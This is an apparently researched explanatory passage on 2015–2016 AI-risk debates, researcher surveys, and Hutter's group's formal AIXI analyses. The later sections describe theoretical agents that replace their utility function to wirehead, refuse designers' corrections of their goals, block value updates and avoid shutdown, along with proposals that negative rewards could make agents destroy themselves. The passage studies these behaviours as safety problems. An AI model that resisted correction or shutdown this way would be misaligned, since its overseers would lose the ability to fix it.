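Several senior researchers accepted that machines might become very capable but doubted that runaway self-improvement was possible. In October 2015 Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and a former AAAI president, published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They wrote that runaway self-improvement "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning.

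Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Many problems in AI, such as finding the best plan under many constraints, belong to a class called NP-hard. For these, the number of steps taken by the best known general methods can grow exponentially. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine k times as fast can handle only about log₂ k more parts in the same time. A thousandfold increase in speed would take it from 50 parts to about 60, so simply adding hardware would soon stop helping.

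A separate essay, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), set out what a machine would need to do to get round this. The machine would have to run experiments on the world, discover structure that makes hard problems simpler, use these discoveries to design new algorithms and hardware, and give the new systems enough autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich considered experiments and automated design already feasible, and he doubted that many computer scientists would claim to have found all the useful shortcuts. He knew of no system that gave its successors autonomy, which was the only step he considered dangerous.

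Dietterich wrote that, with enough repetition, "we cannot rule out the possibility" of an intelligence explosion. To prevent one, he relied on people as well as complexity. People would limit the resources they gave to a newly designed system, which he thought easy because engineers do it whenever they test something. His critics could reply that this works only if every laboratory is willing to keep the limit, even when a system would be more useful without it.

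In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, collected six arguments for why he thought the singularity improbable. He defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

- A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so speed alone does not produce intelligence.
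- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and there is no reason to think it is a tipping point.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do the task.
- Improvements may become smaller and harder to find.
- Physical laws, and perhaps the nature of intelligence itself, may set a ceiling.
- Exponential growth in performance cannot keep up with some problems, and no amount of it will solve undecidable ones.

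The fourth argument has a simple mathematical form. If a machine starts at level 1, improves by 1/2, and then gains half as much each time, its level is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … and never goes above 2. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Roman Yampolskiy correctly noted that some series with shrinking terms grow without limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. But that series takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, which would hardly look like an explosion unless each generation arrived much faster than the last. Neither series is evidence of how AI would actually improve.

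Yampolskiy's reply on complexity is more convincing. People cannot solve undecidable problems either, so a machine could be far more intelligent than people without solving them. Walsh conceded that complexity theory is largely about worst cases, whereas AI often uses rules of thumb that work well enough in practice. Everitt and colleagues called Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", in part because AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human. Yampolskiy thought Walsh's strongest point was probably the distinction between performing a task and improving at it. Yampolskiy had made arguments similar to Walsh's in 2015 and differed from him mainly in thinking a singularity more likely than not.

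Walsh's conclusion was narrower than his title suggests. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to do much of the painful programming themselves. If he was right, society would have more time to respond, but Russell's problem of giving a machine the wrong objective would remain.

### Did long-term worries distract from present harms?

Some academics thought that discussing long-term risk drew attention away from existing problems. Michael Littman of Brown University worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy and power grids shutting down after an overreaction. He called it unrealistic to predict that computers would suddenly turn on people.

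Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, who worked at two universities in Gothenburg, objected in *AI Dangers* (2017) that much of the argument for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, and they thought a sensible response required an estimate of the risk and an understanding of the technology behind it. In their view, climate change met that standard but superintelligence did not. They considered job losses from automation a real and present threat, and cited estimates that up to half of the jobs in countries such as Sweden and the United States could disappear within a few decades.

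They based their scepticism on the state of AI at the time. Faster chips did not automatically produce better AI, progress came in irregular spurts, and deep learning had succeeded at narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data. The point about labelled data is weaker now, since large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Their demand for a proper estimate of the risk is harder to answer. They also approved of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because it tied safety concerns to real machine-learning research.

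Dietterich and Horvitz shared the concern about priorities but did not want researchers to choose between near-term and long-term work. They urged computer scientists to concentrate on five kinds of near-term risk:

| Risk | Their example or concern | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A learning system meets a situation nobody foresaw | A second process that monitors the system and intervenes |
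| Cyberattacks | An attacker alters the training data or the system's preferences | Proof that a system can survive a large attack before it makes high-stakes decisions |
| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 125 mph | Systems that work out what people intend and ask when unsure |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from an autopilot without understanding the situation | Systems that predict when a person will be needed and brief them |
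| Social and economic effects | Automation widens the gap between output and wages | Economic policies that share the gains |

The car and Russell's paper-clip machine both go wrong because they carry out an instruction that leaves out something people care about. Dietterich and Horvitz described many stories of out-of-control superintelligences as versions of this problem. They treated it as an existing engineering problem, while Russell expected it to become more dangerous as machines became more capable. Methods developed for the car might help with more capable machines, but only if they still work when a machine is better than its users at finding loopholes.

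Their essay also called for long-term research. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control "via any pathway", even if the risk seemed very small and far in the future. They wanted deeper study of superintelligence and of other ways people might lose control, even temporarily. For example, an autonomous system without great intelligence could be dangerous if it had access to weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules and nobody supervised it closely.

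The charge of distraction applies better to press coverage than to research funding. Coverage of superintelligence did crowd out duller subjects, as Selman complained, but FLI's grants also paid for a good deal of near-term work. Russell and Max Tegmark also rejected the suggestion that concern about advanced AI was hostility to technology. In *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* (2015), they called managing the effects of powerful technology "common sense".

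### Two reports from the autumn of 2016

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that commissions a report on AI every few years. Its founding description listed loss of control among its subjects, including whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible and what research would help people understand and address the danger. The first report, published in September 2016, covered the subject only briefly. The panel of mostly academic experts found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They said nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, and thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future.

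The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) accepted the view of industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It reasoned that the right policies for the near future would be almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. It recommended that governments deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and support some research on longer-term ones. Dietterich and Horvitz had recommended something similar a year earlier, with more urgency about the long term.

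### Did the two sides really disagree?

Alexander thought the supposed controversy was mostly an illusion. In his view, both sides wanted a few bright people to begin work on the problem, without panic or a ban on AI research. He wrote that they disagreed about "when we should start preparing", not about when human-level AI would arrive. Viktoriya Krakovna agreed in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) that there was less controversy than one might expect. She was a founder of FLI, which had an interest in presenting the field as united.

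Some of the best-known sceptics still thought long-term risk deserved some attention. LeCun wanted precautions, Selman wanted a few people working on the problem, and Horvitz told an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort. Horvitz and Selman had chaired an AAAI panel in 2008–09 that took a similar view. Most of its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, but they still recommended research on how complex systems might behave in unexpected ways.

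Alexander's description of the sceptics fits others badly. Etzioni and Littman rejected the account of how a disaster would happen, and Dubhashi and Lappin thought AI was too immature for anyone to assess the risk or plan a meaningful response. Davis thought that making a machine ethical would be comparatively easy. Alexander also thought that sceptics opposed any ban, but Davis would have accepted a halt well before human-level AI.

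Alexander admitted that there were serious differences over how quickly to act. These depended largely on whether people thought AI might go from human-level to far beyond it too fast for anyone to respond. Waiting for more capable systems to study is reasonable for someone who expects decades of gradual improvement, but not for someone who expects a sudden jump. The disagreement about when to start therefore often came from different predictions about AI progress, which Walsh's paper and Dietterich's essay both address. Alexander was right that few senior academics dismissed all research on the subject, but he understated the remaining disagreements.

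### Where some of them stand now

Several signatories of the mild 2015 letter have since taken much stronger positions. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This was a large change for Bengio, who had thought in 2015 that there was plenty of time.

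LeCun has moved the other way, if at all. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon becoming powerful enough to endanger people was nonsense. Sutton has changed little. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still thought digital intelligence would inevitably succeed humanity, and suggested people could choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

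## What did surveys of AI researchers show?

The professors whom journalists quoted on AI risk in 2015 mostly had strong views, so their remarks are poor evidence of what their colleagues thought. Questionnaires offered a better way to find out, and they were not new. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about 1972. About half of those who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs called that risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

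### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They avoided the term AGI because they thought it would link the survey to one camp, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. They also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

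| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
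| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

The last column averages the probabilities that respondents gave, so it does not show what share of them expected things to go badly. For the most cited authors, the 21% is the sum of 13% for a bad outcome and 8% for a catastrophe. On average, they gave good outcomes a 60% probability.

The totals are a poor guide to mainstream opinion. More than 40% of the replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were committed to pursuing general intelligence and knew Müller and Bostrom as organisers. People who thought the subject misguided were probably less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 17 of the most cited authors who had not replied. Two answered, and both expected HLMI sooner than the rest of their group, but two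 replies are too few to show whether non-respondents held different views.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI suspected that mainstream researchers would be more cautious than Bostrom's respondents. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig among those who replied.

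The survey's only question was when we will achieve superintelligence. It used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, 92.5% of respondents, including those who answered "never", did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. He inferred that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

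Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni's survey had not asked about a threat. His conclusion, they argued, followed only if a danger more than 25 years away was no danger, and by that reasoning people could also ignore climate change. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have been in the same group, since he thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early.

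Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 as the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, so most AAAI fellows could be expected to put superintelligence later than 2041. Their argument seems right. Of Etzioni's four answers, only "never" rules out a threat from superintelligence, and three-quarters of the fellows did not choose it.

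Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own figure. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They did not mention that only 29 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives only the average answer, 21%, which doesn't show whether more than half chose 15% or higher. If 15 people had said 5% and the other 14 had said 38%, the average would still be 21%. The claim may well be correct, because Dafoe and Russell could have calculated it from the raw data, which Müller and Bostrom put online. But Etzioni had a larger sample of eminent researchers and a higher response rate, though he asked a less useful question.

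Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three wanted to judge claims about AI risk by data, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell", and did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

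A much larger survey was already finished by then. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with Dafoe and two others, invited 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Between May and June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 82% worked in academia, so this was largely a survey of university researchers.

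Grace and colleagues made the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to the three points each respondent gave for probability against time, then averaged the curves, F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t). The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

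Respondents then assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and assigned probabilities to the same five outcomes that Müller and Bostrom had used. The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

The survey also quoted Russell's argument about misaligned objectives, including a mathematical version. In that version, if a system can affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Respondents were then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem.

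| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% |
| A very important problem | 34% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important. But 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. About a quarter considered it easier than other problems, and a third harder.

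In the same survey, nearly half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and about 11% wanted less. But the questionnaire defined this research broadly. One of its four examples was policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI, which a researcher could want more of without caring about AGI.

Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, thought the respondents accepted the arguments for concern but were not concerned. He estimated on Slate Star Codex that 14% believed hostile, superintelligent AI might arrive soon. He got this figure by multiplying the shares who held three views (50%, 40% and 70%), which is valid only if the views are unrelated. He admitted that he had no individual answers to check this. Moreover, the 70% is the share who thought Russell had identified an important problem, which is a much weaker claim than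 that AI would be hostile. Many respondents may have thought that the problem was real but that it was too early to work on it.

### How the wording moved the dates

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI. These forecasts are inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

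Before answering the question about all occupations, these respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Alexander similarly suggested that respondents gave a late date for AI research because they knew in detail how hard their own work was.

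Forecasts also depended on whether the question asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives simple medians, which differ a little from the combined forecast. People asked for the year by which HLMI was 50% likely gave a median answer of 40 years from then, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, when 50% would have been consistent. Etzioni, Müller and Bostrom had all asked for dates, which tends to produce earlier forecasts.

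Forecasts also varied widely between respondents. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Yet more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

### Walsh's comparison with the public

In January and February 2017, Toby Walsh surveyed 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 101 robotics researchers. For comparison, he also surveyed 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the readers.

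Walsh pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 was closest to that of his non-experts, and attributed this to their many respondents from AGI conferences. This explains only part of the gap with Walsh's experts, because the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050. Walsh's questionnaire may also have contributed. Respondents first had to say which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation, and the 2016 survey suggests that thinking about jobs leads people to give later dates. The questionnaire cannot explain why his experts and non-experts disagreed, since both groups answered the same questions. Walsh does not give response rates, so it is hard to know how typical his experts were.

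### What changed in later rounds

AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with mostly the same questions. The answers from the December 2024 round were not published until September 2026. For that round, they invited authors from six conferences and journals, up from two in 2016.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
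|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved about 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after barely changing for six years. Forecasts for tasks and occupations remained inconsistent, with a gap of 56 years in 2024.

Researchers also became more supportive of safety work. In 2022, 69% wanted it to have more priority, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

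The later surveys also asked directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the 2024 round. The mean hardly rose, and because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The 5% from 2016 is not directly comparable, because that question assumed HLMI would exist and asked about extremely bad outcomes in general.

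### How much weight the answers can bear

The 2016 survey answers show that some serious AI researchers saw a chance of human-level AI before 2050, contrary to what Alexander had often heard. They also show that few machine-learning researchers considered Russell's problem urgent.

The results also depend on who replies. Only about a tenth of those invited in 2024 did, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Respondents to the 2016 survey were less cited and had spent fewer years in the field than a sample of people who did not respond. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected HLMI, but they did not report the same check for views on risk. Self-selection can have a large effect. For example, people who came to a 2026 Harvard event on AI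 risk put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% on average before it began.

The answers are much weaker evidence about what will happen. Averaging forecasts reduces individual errors but not shared ones. A third of the 2016 respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI might arrive. By the end of 2024, the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. If the later forecast is closer to the truth, the typical researcher of 2016 was wrong by about two decades, and Etzioni's 25-year horizon would have covered much of the period in which HLMI was likely to arrive.

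## How did Marcus Hutter's group analyse agents that can change or destroy themselves?

Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) studied an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, so the group had little need for predictions of when AGI would arrive. Its students and junior researchers around 2016 included Tom Everitt, Jan Leike, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani, Jarryd Martin and John Aslanides. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter published a paper with Filan and Daswani on agents that can rewrite their own goals, and another with Martin on agents that can die.

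### The AIXI model

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, treats its surroundings as an unknown computer program. It considers every program that could have produced its percepts so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. At step t it chooses

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p for which the output U(p, a₁…aₘ) begins with e₁…eₘ.

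- m is the last step the agent cares about.
- aₖ is the action at step k, and eₖ is the percept that follows it, made up of an observation and a reward rₖ.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. It reads the actions one at a time and prints a percept after each.
- ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.
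- ξ is the total weight of the programs that would print those percepts in response to those actions.
- Σ_eₖ adds up the possible percepts at step k, and max_aₖ picks the best action there.

The agent has already seen the percepts before step t, so any program that would have printed something else is ruled out. The calculation then works backwards from step m, averaging over what might happen and choosing the best action at each step. No computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever print its next percept.

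In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter explained why uncomputable agents such as AIXI are still worth studying. A theory of them could guide people who build real agents, make those agents easier to understand, and help people control them. Researchers who want control methods before AGI exists cannot yet know how engineers will build it, so they have to reason from properties that very capable agents are likely to share. An ideal model also helps to separate problems, because if AIXI does something dangerous, the cause is not a lack of intelligence and a faster computer would not help. Martin and colleagues warned, however, that real agents might behave differently from uncomputable ones.

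### Agents that can replace their goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, expressed this argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

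Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have maximum utility however badly it played.

In the model, each action has two parts, aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁). The agent does ǎₜ in the world and chooses uₜ₊₁ as its utility function for the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a single policy can respond differently as the history grows. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent could make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but if an agent with this freedom keeps its goals, a more limited agent that evaluates actions the same way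 should keep them too.

The three agents differ only in their value functions, which give the expected total utility of each action. In each formula below, E is the expected value, k runs over the current step t and all later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

- A *hedonistic* agent maximises E[Σ γ^(k−t) uₖ₊₁]. It scores each step with the utility function it will have chosen by then.
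- An *ignorant* agent maximises E[Σ γ^(k−t) uₜ]. It scores every step with its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would always be in charge.
- A *realistic* agent also maximises E[Σ γ^(k−t) uₜ], but it predicts what it will do under whatever policy its modifications leave in charge.

Suppose the chess agent makes only two moves, with no discounting. Its original utility function u₁ gives 0.8 for a good move and 0.1 for a bad one. On the first move only, it can also swap u₁ for the function that always returns 1. After a swap it has no reason to play well, so assume its second move would be bad.

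| Agent | Value of keeping u₁ | Value of swapping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | Keeps u₁ |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so this policy achieves the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ) (10 if γ is 0.9). The theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the swap, so foresight alone does not solve the problem. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximum utility, and people might struggle to stop it.

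The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in how they modify it. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself at any time or never do so. The danger is that it modifies itself by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock that damages its computer. The damage changes the rover's future policy, but an ignorant value function does not account for that change.

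The reassuring theorem is about the realistic agent. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by u₁, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a new policy that would act worse after some possible percept. A realistic agent would foresee this and value the new policy less than the old one, so an optimal agent would not have adopted it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

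The agent therefore needs to foresee what its modifications will do and judge them by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues admitted that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because their value function is the expected u₁-utility of what will actually happen. The theorem also shows that every optimal policy is safe in this way. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that a safe optimal policy exists, which is also true of ignorant agents. The theorem does not rule out wireheading, in which a realistic agent makes the chess program report false wins. The group treated that as a separate problem.

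### What if the original goal is wrong?

The same theorem protects u₁ even if u₁ was a mistake. Suppose the chess agent's designers realise that they scored the moves wrongly and offer to replace u₁ with a better function. If the corrected agent's second move would be one that u₁ scores at 0.1, a realistic agent values the correction at 0.9, the same as the useless swap, and refuses it.

Everitt and colleagues listed this among the unsolved problems of realistic agents. They also pointed out that in some designs, agents learn their values by updating u₁. A realistic agent of this kind would want to stop the updates, because they would make its later self pursue different goals. It might also remove any tendency to explore that its designers had built in, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

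A designer could avoid the updating problem by giving the agent a fixed utility function that depends on what people turn out to want. Learning would then change the agent's beliefs but not its goal. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed an idea of this kind.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in the later paper *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions, partly because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense. This gives designers more goals to choose from, but they still have to choose a good one. Wyeth and Hutter required the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that the very distant future cannot matter too much. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always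 better.

### Death as missing probability

An agent that protects its goals usually also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Martin and colleagues found that, for agents like AIXI, this depends on whether the rewards are positive or negative, a distinction that normally makes no difference.

Their starting point was a technical oddity. Suppose that after some action AIXI's model gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and no other percept is possible. The probabilities add up to only 0.9. This can happen because some programs stop printing, and no general method can weed them out. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a *semimeasure*. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies. In general, after a history h and an action a, the chance of death in an environment ν is

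L(ha) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | ha).

An agent in this model acts only in response to a percept. If no percept comes, it can never act again, which is a reasonable definition of death.

Martin and colleagues then proved that this is equivalent to a more familiar model, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives a reward of 0 for ever. Every policy has the same value in both models, because missing futures and futures with zero reward both add nothing to the total. Although nobody chose this value, AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a value of exactly 0.

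Suppose an agent can stay on a clifftop and receive a reward of 0.5 at each step, or jump off and die. Over two steps, with no discounting, staying is worth 1 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. If every reward is 1 lower, staying gives −0.5 at each step, a total of −1, but jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and so would not change the agent's behaviour. Here it does not apply to death, which keeps its value of 0. A designer could prevent this by adding an explicit death state and lowering its reward too. The death state would then give a reward of −1 at each step, jumping would be worth −2, and the agent would stay where it was.

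The general theorems concern an agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If its rewards are always negative, it takes an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than improve itself into a superintelligence. Unlike other automatic shutdown schemes, this would not require anyone to specify in advance what level of intelligence was too dangerous. But the agent would act as soon as it found a way to die, which might be long before it was dangerous or useful, and it might harm people in the process. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that a suicidal agent would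 itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

They also found that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes overconfident about its survival. If each step carries a 10% risk of death, AIXI compares this hypothesis with one that has the same percepts but no risk. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 1/200 of what they were. Only the agent's own death could raise them again, and it cannot learn from that. AIXI can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped off one.

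All these results depend on treating missing probability as death, and Hutter has since questioned that interpretation. In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong argument for it. They suggested that missing probability could instead represent complete ignorance of what comes next. The agent would then consider every way of assigning the missing probability and plan for the worst.

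When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a future of zeros, and the two interpretations give the same values. They give different values when the rewards change. In the clifftop example, if rewards can be as low as −1 after the subtraction, the worst case after jumping is −2, so the agent no longer prefers death and does not jump.

Planning for the worst can also make an agent take more risks. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If missing probability means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at each step, so always taking the risky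 action is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter did not claim that ignorance justifies this kind of pessimism, so neither interpretation is clearly right.

### How much depends on the agent's first beliefs?

Leike and Hutter (2015) described a more general weakness of AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI's formula depends on the choice of universal computer U, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. The choice matters little for pure prediction, where changing U adds at most a fixed number of errors, but they showed that it can be disastrous for an agent that has to act.

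They proved this with what they called a dogmatic prior, where a prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. For some choices of U, this environment has so much weight that AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. Because AIXI never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI might get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

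Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence and is not the best possible agent in any objective sense. A claim about how AIXI would behave therefore means little unless it holds for every universal Turing machine U or comes with a good reason for choosing a particular one. The self-modification theorems avoid this problem because they do not assume a particular prior. But they only guarantee that a realistic agent's choices are good according to its own beliefs, so an agent with dogmatic beliefs could keep its goal unchanged and still pursue it very badly.

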